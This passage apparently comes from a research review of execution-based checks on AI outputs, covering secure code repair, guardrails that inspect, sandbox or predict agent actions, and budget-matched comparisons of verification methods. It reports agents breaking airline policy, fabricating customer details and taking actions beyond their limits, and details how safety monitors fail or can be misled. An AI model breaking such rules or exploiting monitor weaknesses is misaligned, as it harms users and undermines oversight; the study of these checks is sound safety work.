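In a separate, more direct comparison, models judged CWEval examples whose correct verdicts were known, using either the source code or a record of what the program did when it ran. GPT-5.2 was right 61.2% of the time from the code and 88.0% from the record. The number of judgements was the same, so the advantage came from seeing the program's behaviour. But the benchmark supplied the attacks, and in practice a system must find them itself.

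FALCON helped less on the larger projects that Zhao and colleagues assembled. Averaged over three kinds of agent software, the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security criterion rose by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points across four models. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. The agents without FALCON did not get the same number of extra rounds.

### How much comes from another attempt?

The cleanest comparison with equal attempts concerns crashes rather than attacks. *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) tested whether a program leaves its data correct if it stops halfway and someone runs it again. A refund program might credit a customer, crash before marking the order as refunded, and credit the customer again on the second run.

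Ten models each tried to repair the same 265 unsafe programs. Every prompt included the requirement and the fact that testing had found the program unsafe. One version of the prompt included only this information, another added a diagnosis from software that reads the code, and a third added the failed crash test. With each version, the model had one attempt at the repair before the result was scored.

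Showing the model the failed test raised the success rate by an average of 3.2 points compared with the prompt with no details (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.7). The diagnosis, which didn't require running the program, raised it by 4.9 points. The four strongest models already repaired 85 to 96% of the programs without either.

Those small gains measure only the value of the extra details in the longer prompts. Even the shortest prompt told the model that its program had failed, which the researchers had learned by running it. Simply trying again doesn't fully explain the repairs, because the four strongest models succeeded in 87 to 97% of repairs but in only 59 to 81% of cases when they wrote the program from scratch with an explicit request for crash safety.

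The security gain most clearly due to execution is better judgment of known attacks, because only the evidence changed in that comparison. FALCON's repair results suggest that better judgment can lead to more secure programs, at least when the system also has reliable rules for recognizing a violation. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (SecTDD) shows that feedback can remove flaws from working programs, though some of the repairs might have happened on another attempt without feedback.

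The gains from showing the model tests in advance, and most of SecGent's gain, come from better instructions. MACGEN's gain comes from some mixture of advice, review and extra calls. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by telling the model which attacks to expect, then run the code to find the remaining flaws.

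## Does checking an agent's actions make it safer, and what does the task lose?

An agent's action may delete a file or cancel a booking immediately, so most of the checks in this section run before the action takes effect. An agent counts as safe here if it breaks no rule and causes no damage. An agent that does nothing would meet this definition, so task completion matters too.

### Three ways to check an action

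*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to publish a draft summary report that still contains private identifiers. A system could inspect the action before allowing it, for instance by searching the draft for identifiers. It could also try the action in a sandbox and examine the published copy, or ask a model to predict what publishing the draft would do.

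Inspecting an agent's action takes few resources, but it covers only what a rule can test. Running the action in a sandbox can reveal more, provided the sandbox behaves like the real environment. Predicting the action's effects requires neither a rule nor a sandbox, but the prediction can be wrong. It is also not an execution-grounded check, because nothing runs.

### Inspecting commands and edits

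Althoubi tested inspection on 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a public collection, and the rest were invalid commands made by altering valid ones. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

Parsing the command and looking up the program caught every malformed command and every nonexistent program, which together made up half the errors, and rejected no valid commands. Looking up the options caught 91.6% of the made-up ones but also rejected 198 valid commands, because the option lists taken from help texts had gaps. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only if it fails parsing or the program lookup, and warning the agent about a suspicious option instead of blocking it.

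A 10% false alarm rate would be a burden on long tasks. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in *n* valid commands would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for 10 commands and 88% for 20. But the false alarms came from only 95 of the tools, so some tasks would have several and others none. Most real commands are valid, unlike those in the benchmark. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, about two-thirds of the commands the checker flagged would be valid.

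Catching invalid commands prevents little damage, because many of them would have failed with an error message anyway. Althoubi's results on file edits are more relevant to damage. Agents often specify an edit by line number. If someone has added a line near the top of the file since the agent read it, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and still reports success. In tests with 640 edits to Python files, a shift of one line made line-number edits corrupt 99.1% of the files.

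Edits that quote the text to be replaced are much safer, because the software can reject an edit if it can't find the text. However, it also rejects some good edits. When the file had changed, loose matching applied 97.7% of edits correctly and put 2.3% in the wrong place. A stricter method, which rejects any ambiguous match, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of comparable edits. An agent could reread the file and try again after a rejection, but the experiment did not measure how many good edits this would recover.

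### Rules that raise task success

A check can also compare a proposed action with a policy and the current records. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The airline's policy forbids certain cancellations, but the booking tool carries out any request in the right format. Before the agent changes anything, four small programs called gates use the database to check whether the policy allows the change. When a gate blocks an action, it returns a reason, and the agent can try something else.

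With GPT-4o mini, an old model, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The researchers repeated the experiment with new random seeds and got almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With GPT-5.2, task success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.4 to 20.8 points), but that test was small and they did not repeat it.

Checking actions did not reduce task success overall, because an agent that broke the policy usually failed the task. The benchmark grades the final state of the database, and a forbidden cancellation makes that state wrong. Blocking the cancellation gave the agent a chance to finish correctly. Of the 31 additional successes in the first experiment, 25 came from tasks in which a gate had blocked an action.

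The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another gate was right only 5% of the time. Gates added little in a retail setting where the tools already enforced the rules. The gain could be smaller on new tasks, because the researchers selected the four gates using the older model and the repeat used the same 50 tasks.

Other monitors can raise far more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

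### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, got a much less favourable result when a language model did the checking. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark. In the simplest design, the agent acted directly. In another, the same model planned the next step, proposed an action, and then, with the policy rules in its prompt, approved or rejected it. After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal, up to three attempts per turn.

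The researchers divided successful tasks into *safe successes*, where the agent reaches the goal without breaking a rule, and *unsafe successes*, where it reaches the goal but breaks a rule. Safe success is the agent version of joint success.

| Model and tasks | Verifier | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | No | 22.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Yes | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
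| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | No | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Yes | 21.5% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | No | 28.7% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Yes | 25.3% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | No | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Yes | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant actions the agent proposed, but the agent safely completed only 0.6% of tasks. This is partly because interception is measured per action and safety per task, and a single violation makes the whole task unsafe. If an agent proposed ten non-compliant actions per task and the verifier missed each with 5.9% probability, at least one would get through in about 46% of tasks.

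That arithmetic can't explain a safe success rate near zero. The larger problem was that the agent used made-up customer or order details in 93.7% of this model's retail runs, and a verifier that only reads text is poor at tracing where such details came from.

The agent completed almost no tasks safely without the verifier, so the low figures are not evidence that the verifier ruined tasks that would otherwise have been completed safely. Overall success fell only for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, by 3.4 points, and safe success rose by 4 points there. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since adding the planner and verifier multiplied the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 2.0 to 2.8.

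A rejection sometimes led the agent to complete the task safely. In one airline task, the agent tried to change a customer's flights without checking who the customer was. The verifier rejected this, so the agent asked for either a passport number or an email address and ZIP code, confirmed the customer's identity and then changed the flights.

Agents with the policy-based verifier succeeded in 6 to 24% of the runs that included a rejection, depending on the model and the type of task. But these models rarely succeeded even without a rejection. Across all the runs with a verifier, the success rate was 21.3% when there were no rejections or tool errors and 18.7% when there were rejections but no tool errors. Rejections seem to have reduced success less than the 6 to 24% range suggests.

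Larger models might respond better to a rejection. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no independent replication of the Verifier Tax figures. They rated the certainty of this evidence very low. They cite two other benchmarks with a similar gap between safe actions and safe completion. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule, even though no verifier blocked its actions. On the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap substantially.

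The survey also describes a study of household agents in which a monitor estimated the probability of a future violation. The monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. Monitoring therefore need not greatly reduce the amount of work completed, but none of the 38 studies compared this kind of monitor with strict blocking on the same tasks.

### Asking a model what will happen

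Zhao and colleagues studied checks in which a second model call predicts the consequences of an agent's action and estimates the risk before the agent acts. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no access to predictions. In the second, it could ask for one. In the third, every action had to pass a gate that blocked those with a high predicted risk. After a block, the agent received the prediction and proposed a new action, which went through the gate again.

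One set of tasks consisted of digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report. The benchmark gives each agent two scores out of 100, one for rule adherence and one for task completion. The rule adherence score falls when an agent exceeds its limits on tools, data or information sharing. The task completion score includes partial credit for unfinished work.

| Model | Adherence, no prediction | Adherence, optional | Adherence, required | Completion, no prediction | Completion, optional | Completion, required |
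|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Requiring predictions raised adherence for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Task completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and changed little for the other two. On average, the gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

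Results were less consistent on simulated household tasks, where the benchmark measures how often an agent both finishes the task and passes every safety check. With the gate, this rate rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and fell slightly for the other two models.

Optional predictions did little for safety. In the digital workflows, agents asked for at least one prediction in 25 to 47% of runs and changed their planned action after roughly nine in ten predictions. But an unsafe action became a safe one in at most 20% of the recorded cases. Agents could also take a favourable prediction as permission. In one run, an agent asked for a prediction about a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

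The predictions were often unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues tested them on recorded runs, models could have high overall accuracy but miss many of the risky actions, especially when predicting several steps ahead. Accuracy is misleading when most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

A gate can also allow an action it has just blocked. One household agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predicted risk was 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate let it proceed even though the strip was still live. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) found that irrelevant features of the text can also sway a model's decision to block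 an action.

### A placebo control for the check

The gate interrupts the agent and blocks some of its actions, which could increase adherence even if the predictions don't help. To separate the effect of the predictions from that of the gate, Zhao and colleagues kept the gate but changed the feedback.

In the inverted version, software reversed each prediction, including the score that decides whether an action may proceed, so the gate allowed actions the model had predicted to be risky and blocked those it had predicted to be safe. In the sandbox version, the system tried each proposed action in a sandbox, checked the result against the safety rules, and used that evidence instead of a prediction.

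| Feedback | GLM, adherence | GLM, completion | Gemini, adherence | Gemini, completion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Predicted | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Inverted | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

Inverting the gate's warnings raised the adherence score to 87.4 for GLM and 100 for Gemini, while task completion collapsed. If the score depended mainly on accurate warnings, it should have fallen. The likely reason it rose is that most proposed actions are harmless, so an inverted gate blocks most of what the agent tries to do and leaves it few chances to break a rule. Anyone choosing by adherence alone would therefore pick the inverted gate over the real one.

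Other versions kept the verdict on whether an action was risky but removed or damaged the explanation. One replaced the explanation with irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. With Qwen3.5-27B, this replacement raised adherence from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's scores moved in the same directions when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled. For both models, a good explanation seems to have helped the agent more with finishing its work than with obeying the rules. For Gemini, the same changes lowered both scores, so the explanation probably helped with both.

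The sandbox results also differ by model. Compared with no feedback, sandbox feedback raised Gemini's adherence by 12.9 points and its completion by 1.6. It raised GLM's adherence by 9.4 points but lowered its completion by 7.1. Similarly, Qwen3.5-27B gained 7.9 points of adherence but lost 5.3 of completion.

Gemini's results are the best evidence that the information a check reports can make an agent safer. Its adherence was 10.2 points higher with sandbox feedback than with predictions, and it completed at least as much work, which would be hard to achieve by blocking more actions indiscriminately. Its completion score rose by 1.6 points, but this may be noise. Across three sets of runs of Qwen3.5-27B without predictions, completion scores ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 and adherence scores from 76.8 to 78.8. For GLM and Qwen3.5-27B, adherence was slightly lower with the sandbox than with predictions.

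A still better control would be a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random. The altered explanations leave the verdict unchanged, and inversion changes both how much the gate blocks and which actions. Without a random gate, it is unclear how much of the GLM and Qwen3.5-27B gains came from blocking the right actions.

The sandbox also failed to prevent many violations, even though it used real results. It tests one action from the current state, so it can miss an action that is harmless by itself but enables a violation several steps later.

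### Giving the agent somewhere to go

To complete its task without breaking the rules, an agent needs a way to continue after a check flags a problem. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, ran a controlled test of what information the agent should get at that point, but they measured task completion, not safety. Their software examines the results that tools return and never blocks anything. If a result breaks an expected pattern, for example because a price is not positive, the software adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use.

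On tasks with planted faults, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Notes with a general caution worked as well as notes with a specific diagnosis, and their timing made no detectable difference. Removing the list of other tools eliminated the gain, and restoring the list brought it back. A guard that blocks an action might therefore preserve more task completion by naming a permitted alternative, though this experiment did not test blocking.

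An agent can also restart a task after failing a safety check. In *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent finished a task on a virtual computer, and a second model then inspected the files, settings and open windows. If the second model judged the run unsafe, the system reset the computer and the agent tried again with an explanation of what had gone wrong. In one case, the screenshots did not show which files a command had affected, but the inspection revealed that it had made hidden password databases readable by every user.

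This reduced the share of unsafe runs from 30.2% to 17.2%. Completion rates ranged from 43.1% to 50.0% depending on the kind of feedback, and were not consistently higher or lower than without retries. In a preliminary test where the verifier blocked individual actions instead, 19.8% of runs were unsafe.

Retrying works only where a full reset is possible. A company could use it in a test environment, but resetting a computer does not recall an email that has already been sent.

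Access to tools was not enough to detect harm. Chen and colleagues compared verifiers using F1, a score that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms. Tool-using verifiers designed to check task completion scored 29 to 42 out of 100, while a model that only read the screenshots scored 69. SCOUT scored 75 by first listing risks specific to the task and then using tools to investigate them. The same model scored 53 when asked to do both in a single step.

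### Actions that look beneficial in the records

An agent can follow every rule and still do damage if it misjudges the effect of an action. Suppose a company's records show that databases with an extra index respond faster. The index may be the cause, or engineers may have added indexes mainly to lightly used databases that were already fast. An agent that relies on the records could add an index to a busy database and slow it down.

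*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) proposes a formal check for such cases. It starts from a diagram, supplied in advance, of the factors that influence both the action and the outcome. If the records cover those factors, the system adjusts for them, estimates the action's effect and calculates a lower 95% confidence limit. It runs the action only if that limit is at least zero and the cost is acceptable. In an example with a database index, the estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds and the lower limit is 2.85, so the system runs the action.

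If the records omit an important factor, statistical adjustment cannot reveal the action's true effect. CIVeX then calls for an experiment that applies the action at random, provided the action is reversible and requires few resources. Otherwise, it refuses the action.

Rovai compared CIVeX with language models that received the same diagram and data. The table covers artificial cases where a hidden factor makes harmful actions look beneficial and beneficial ones look harmful. The percentages are shares of all cases. A correct decision adds the size of the action's effect to the score, running a harmful action subtracts that amount, and refusing a beneficial one subtracts 30% of it. Running any action also subtracts 0.05.

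| Verifier | Harmful actions run | Beneficial actions run | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.0% | 54.5% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0.0% | 39.4% | 2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 0.0% | 20.0% | 1.65 |
| Language model, one-word verdict | 10.2% | 39.4% | 1.57 |
| Refuse everything | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.99 |

Sonnet let some harmful actions through even though it was instructed to require a lower limit of at least zero. Opus avoided them here by refusing many useful actions. In an easier set of cases with weaker hidden factors, Opus nearly matched CIVeX's score but ran harmful actions in 0.2% of cases, compared with 2.3% for Sonnet and none for CIVeX. Unlike a program, which applies the limit every time, a language model applies it only when its reasoning is correct.

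CIVeX's whole advantage in the harder cases came from the results of randomized experiments, not from the formal analysis by itself. When Rovai removed the option to experiment, CIVeX refused every action and scored the same 0.99 as a system that always refuses. The benchmark supplied the experimental results in ideal form, but a real experiment takes time and could cause some of the harm that the check is meant to prevent.

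If the diagram is correct, CIVeX has at most about a 5% chance of running a harmful action per decision. Rovai tested incorrect diagrams by treating some recorded factors as hidden. CIVeX still ran no harmful actions, but the share of cases in which it ran a beneficial one fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. This test was fairly gentle because the altered diagrams still indicated that something was missing. If the diagram left out a factor without indicating the gap, CIVeX could accept a misleading estimate and approve a harmful action.

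## Do the accuracy gains survive a comparison with the same budget?

A system that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again has called the model at least twice. The second attempt might have succeeded even if nobody had run the first program. CodeT's gain of almost 19 points, for example, came from comparing a program chosen from many with a single attempt. To measure what a check adds, researchers have to give the comparison system everything else the checked system gets. In this section, a correct program is one that passes the hidden tests.

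### What a fair baseline has to match

If a method writes eight programs and then repairs one of them, the baseline should get nine attempts. But best-of-N may use fewer attempts than it is allowed, because it can stop as soon as a program passes the visible tests. On one benchmark in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, İşcan found that best-of-N with this stopping rule used an average of only 2.9 of the 8 permitted attempts. Calls also differ in how much compute they use, so a call to a model with 7 billion parameters shouldn't count the same as a call to one with half a billion.

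Output limits matter too, because a model that reaches the limit can't finish its answer. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) reports a case where one run allowed 512 tokens per answer and its baseline allowed 384. Any difference in accuracy could have come from the longer answers.

Both systems should also have the same information. A method may use the task and the visible tests, but it must not use anything from the hidden tests or a reference solution. This is easy to get wrong. An early version of one of İşcan's methods took the name of the required function from the reference solution. İşcan found the leak and took the name from the visible tests instead.

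Finally, the comparison should use the same software to extract every method's answers from the model's text. Otherwise, a method can score higher just because its parser reads correct answers that another parser misses. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of extraction rules for every method and counts unreadable or cut-off answers as wrong.

### Counting only the tasks that changed

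A paired test of two systems on the same tasks uses only the recoveries and the breakages, because tasks that both systems get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. If the new method made no real difference, each changed task would be equally likely to be a recovery or a breakage. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

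With 10 recoveries and 1 breakage, for example, that probability is 2 × (1 + 11)/2¹¹, or 0.012. With no breakages, it is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, for 6 recoveries and 0.063 for 5. To get below the usual threshold of 0.05, a method needs at least 6 recoveries if it breaks no answers, and at least 8 if it breaks one.

### Too few errors to show a gain

Sethi uses this to work out in advance whether an experiment can succeed. A gate that replaces only wrong answers can't correct more answers than the baseline got wrong. If the test needs 6 recoveries and the baseline made fewer than 6 errors, the experiment can't produce a significant gain. The limit also applies to methods that break some right answers, because that makes a significant gain even harder to reach.

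In one of Sethi's experiments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 60 school mathematics problems and got 4 wrong. Fixing all 4 would give a *p*-value of 0.125, so the experiment could not have distinguished a perfect gate from one that did nothing.

Sethi tested three gates, which are methods that could replace an answer when other samples disagreed with it, and none of them replaced an answer on any of the 60 problems. All three still scored one problem higher than the baseline, as did two voting methods. All five gained the same problem, on which the model had given different answers to identical requests even with random sampling turned off. Sethi therefore recommends reporting how often a gate intervenes, along with the number of initial errors.

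These gates checked whether samples agreed and didn't run any code, but the same arithmetic applies to checks that do. In the chemistry study, only 1% of GPT-5.5's formulas were wrong, so no verifier could have produced a significant gain.

To detect an accuracy gain, using harder tasks would usually help more than adding tasks. A test with 60 tasks would detect a true 5-point gain only 8% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take 157 tasks. But if the error rate stayed the same, those 157 tasks would contain only about 10 errors, and a 5-point gain would mean fixing about 8 of them.

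A high error rate doesn't guarantee a gain either. Sethi also tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 30 simulated household tasks, and it failed 19. One method reworded the prompt and asked the model to choose each action again. Agreement among its choices separated successful runs from failed ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the method succeeded on the same 11 tasks as a single attempt and used 4.6 times as many calls.

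### How many tasks it takes to rule out breakages

Developers often want to know that a check won't make anything worse. Seeing no breakages in a small test is weak evidence of this, and İşcan calculates how weak. If a method breaks a share *r* of tasks, the chance of seeing no breakages in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To rule out a breakage rate above *α*, that chance must be no more than some small number *δ* when *r* equals *α*. This gives

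*n* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

For a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, *α* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.10, so *n* must be at least 45. A limit of 1% would need 230 tasks. Both numbers assume no breakages, and a single breakage would raise them. One of İşcan's benchmarks has only 32 tasks, so even with no breakages, its results would be compatible with a breakage rate of almost 7%.

The rate here is a share of all tasks. If a developer instead wants to limit the share of the baseline's right answers that a method breaks, only the tasks that the baseline got right count toward the 45. A good test set therefore needs enough tasks that the baseline gets wrong to show recoveries, and enough that it gets right to rule out breakages.

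### Twenty-six methods against best-of-N

İşcan's study is the broadest comparison with the same budget in this section. It tested 26 ways of getting more correct programs from small code models without retraining them. The main models were Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion.

For each task, a model wrote eight programs, and the methods that choose among programs all received the same eight. A method that needed extra calls, for instance to repair a program, had to take them from the same budget. The baseline, best-of-N, returned the first program that passed the visible tests. A method counted as successful if it solved every task the baseline solved and at least 6 more.

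Not every method ran on every benchmark, and some of the benchmarks were small. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind of method | Number tested | Example | Result of the example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Self-refutation | 1 | The model attacks its own program, then revises it | 60 of 80 tasks, compared with 55 (*p* = 0.23) |
| Selection | 5 | Choose the program whose outputs agree most with the others | 127 of 164 tasks, compared with 126 |
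| Predicting correctness | 3 | Train a classifier on correct and incorrect programs | Worse than chance |
| Repair | 6 | Show the model a counterexample and ask for a new program | 67.5%, the same as with a placebo prompt |
| Elimination, mixtures and vetoes | 3 | Discard programs that fail extra checks | 2 more tasks out of 32 (*p* = 0.5) |
| Changing the prompt or the sampling | 6 | Add a hint about a suitable algorithm | 78.1%, compared with 84.4% |
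| Moving attempts to harder tasks | 2 | Stop early on easy tasks and spend the savings elsewhere | 0.4 points higher |

None of the 26 succeeded. The smaller tests don't rule out a modest gain, because 80 tasks are too few to confirm an improvement of 5. But İşcan attributes most of the gain from self-refutation to the step-by-step reasoning in its prompt. The refutation itself added only about 1 point.

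Several other gains disappeared on closer inspection. The apparent 19-point advantage of a mixture of five prompting strategies over best-of-20 came from a fault in how the baseline chose among its 20 programs, which included a correct one for 90.6% of tasks. Showing the model a verified solution to a similar problem helped it solve 5 more tasks, but showing it an unverified or unrelated solution helped about as much.

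The method that discarded suspect programs also threw out 47 of 170 correct ones. It avoided breaking any tasks only because it fell back on best-of-N when no programs were left.

The baseline in this study already runs every candidate program on the visible tests and uses the results to choose one. İşcan found that further checks added nothing measurable to this, which does not mean that running code is useless. A comparison with a baseline that never ran code might well have shown a gain.

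### Why the extra methods had so little to work with

Often none of the generated programs was correct. İşcan took 30 hard tasks and doubled the number of attempts from 8 to 16. All the programs were still wrong for 16 tasks, and 11 already had a correct one among the first 8. The extra attempts produced a first correct program for only 3 tasks. A selector can find a correct program only if it passes the visible tests, and that happened in just one of those 3. İşcan calls this the *coverage wall*.

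When a correct program did exist, it was hard to tell from the wrong ones. İşcan took 255 programs that had passed the visible tests and tried to predict from their text which would also pass the hidden tests. The predictions scored 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. The same features predicted almost perfectly (0.985) which programs would pass the visible tests, so those tests had already filtered out the mistakes that were easy to spot.

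A better signal came from running the programs on extra, automatically generated inputs and comparing their behaviour, which predicted hidden failures with a score of 0.798. But it changed no outcomes, because the programs it favoured agreed with the ones the system would have returned anyway.

The remaining explanation concerns voting. If most of the programs that pass the visible tests are right, best-of-N will usually return a right one without help from a selector. İşcan argues that a selector can therefore improve on best-of-N only when most of the passing programs are wrong but at least one is right. This never happened on 26 tasks designed to make it possible, although with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 11%.

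Results on two public benchmarks show how much room there was for improvement. The "perfect choice" column gives the number of tasks in which at least one correct program passed the visible tests. The last column shows a change to the extraction software.

| Benchmark and model | Best-of-8 | Choice by agreement | Perfect choice | Best-of-8, better extraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval+ (164 tasks), DeepSeek 1.3B | 29 | 29 | 29 | 41 |
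| HumanEval+, Qwen 1.5B | 126 | 127 | 133 | 128 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen 0.5B | 114 | 116 | 120 | 115 |
| MBPP+ (370 tasks), DeepSeek 1.3B | 128 | 129 | 139 | 161 |
| MBPP+, Qwen 1.5B | 259 | 260 | 275 | 263 |
| MBPP+, Qwen 0.5B | 199 | 202 | 216 | 202 |

On HumanEval+, even a perfect selector would have gained only 0, 7 and 6 tasks, so the test could hardly have detected a good selector. Sethi has the same problem, but the limit is tighter here because a selector can correct an error only when a correct program is available to select.

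The MBPP+ results are more informative. A perfect selector would have gained 11 to 17 tasks, while choosing by agreement between programs gained 1 to 3. For each model, agreement left 10 to 15 tasks unsolved even though a correct program was available. These tasks make up about 3 to 4% of MBPP+, so cases where a better selector could help aren't quite as rare as the 26 designed tasks suggest.

### The gain that came from reading the code properly

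Only one method raised accuracy, and it isn't among the 26 because it doesn't judge whether a program is right. DeepSeek-Coder often wrote correct programs that the extraction software couldn't use. For example, the model might name a function `Add` when the tests called `add`, or surround the code with prose.

İşcan wrote a more tolerant extractor that finds the function and gives it the name used in the visible tests. It runs only if no program has passed, and it returns the extracted program only if that program passes the visible tests. It needs no extra model calls.

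For DeepSeek, this solved 12 more tasks on HumanEval+ and 33 more on MBPP+, which is better than a perfect selector could have done with the old extractor. Both gains were highly significant. The two Qwen models gained only 1 to 4 tasks on these benchmarks because they made fewer formatting mistakes.

A fair comparison therefore has to use the same extraction software throughout. If İşcan had built the better extractor into one of the 26 methods but not into the baseline, that method would have seemed to improve DeepSeek's programming when it had only extracted the programs more accurately.

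### When the same model checks the result

Another study, by Lin and colleagues, tested a check added to a baseline that already ran code. They collected 10,198 multiple-choice questions in the style of two professional finance exams. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program for each question, and the system ran it. GPT-4o then received the program, its result and the chosen option, and checked whether the sign, units and size of the answer made sense.

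On 369 hard questions, the model flagged 50 answers and changed 47. It corrected 11 wrong answers and made 10 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 0.27 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.17 to 2.71). The other 26 changes did not affect the score.

The likely explanation for this result is that the check gave the model no new evidence. Running the program had already handled the arithmetic, and a model that misunderstands a finance rule will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews its own work. Lin and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but not proven. A shortage of errors can't explain the result, because GPT-4o got only about 13% right when it answered almost the same questions directly, so there must have been roughly 300 errors to find.

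Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They gave GPT-4o finance formulas to use in its programs, chosen by two different search methods. When the two resulting answers disagreed, a verifier saw both programs and their results and picked one. This raised accuracy to 68.9%, from 68.1% with the second search method alone. But GPT-4o scored 69.4% with no formulas and no verifier. The verifier recovered some of the accuracy lost by adding the formulas, but the full system still did no better than GPT-4o without either.

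### Database queries: losses in one version, gains in another

In *From Questions to Queries to Insights*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter code model answer 300 questions about 4.4 million road crashes in Wisconsin. The basic system looks up the relevant columns in the database's dictionary, writes a query, checks that the query is valid and runs it. It answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added several versions of a loop that judges the result and tries again if the result looks wrong.

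| What the researchers added | Accuracy | Recoveries | Breakages | *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 80.7% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Rules about suspicious results | 81.0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A model as judge | 80.7% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge, rules and a vote among five queries | 75.0% | 6 | 23 | 0.002 |
| Judge with dictionary definitions | 83.0% | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| The same judge, with the query's results used in the feedback | 83.7% | 10 | 1 | 0.012 |

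The version with voting took almost four times as long as the basic system and was much less accurate. Several queries can share the same mistake, so the most common result may be wrong. The rules also rejected some good answers because they treated an empty table or a single row as suspicious, even though that is sometimes the right answer.

The better versions gave the judge the dictionary's definitions of the columns in the query and of similar columns. In one case, a question about motorcycles had led to a query on a column called BIKEFLAG. The definition showed that this column recorded bicycles, and the revised query used the correct column. In the last version, the model that rewrote the query also received the first rows of the result, the definitions, a suggested repair pattern and the queries it had already tried.

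Most of the gain seems to come from the definitions. The plain judge also saw the query's results and could ask for up to three attempts, but it produced no net gain. Adding the definitions gained 7 questions, and the richer feedback gained another 2, too few to separate from chance. Even with the definitions, the judge accepted 31 of 55 wrong answers in a test on recorded results.

The gain might not survive a strict comparison. The last version made extra attempts on 43 questions, but the researchers didn't test the basic system with the same number of extra attempts and no judge. They also designed the two successful versions after studying failures on the same 300 questions, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

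### Combining programs with answers in words

*ACED* (Lu, Geng and Luo, 2026) uses programs to check answers that a model has worked out in words. A language model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and the most common answer becomes the default. A code model, which sees only the problem, writes 16 programs. The system then replaces the default only if the programs provide enough reason to do so.

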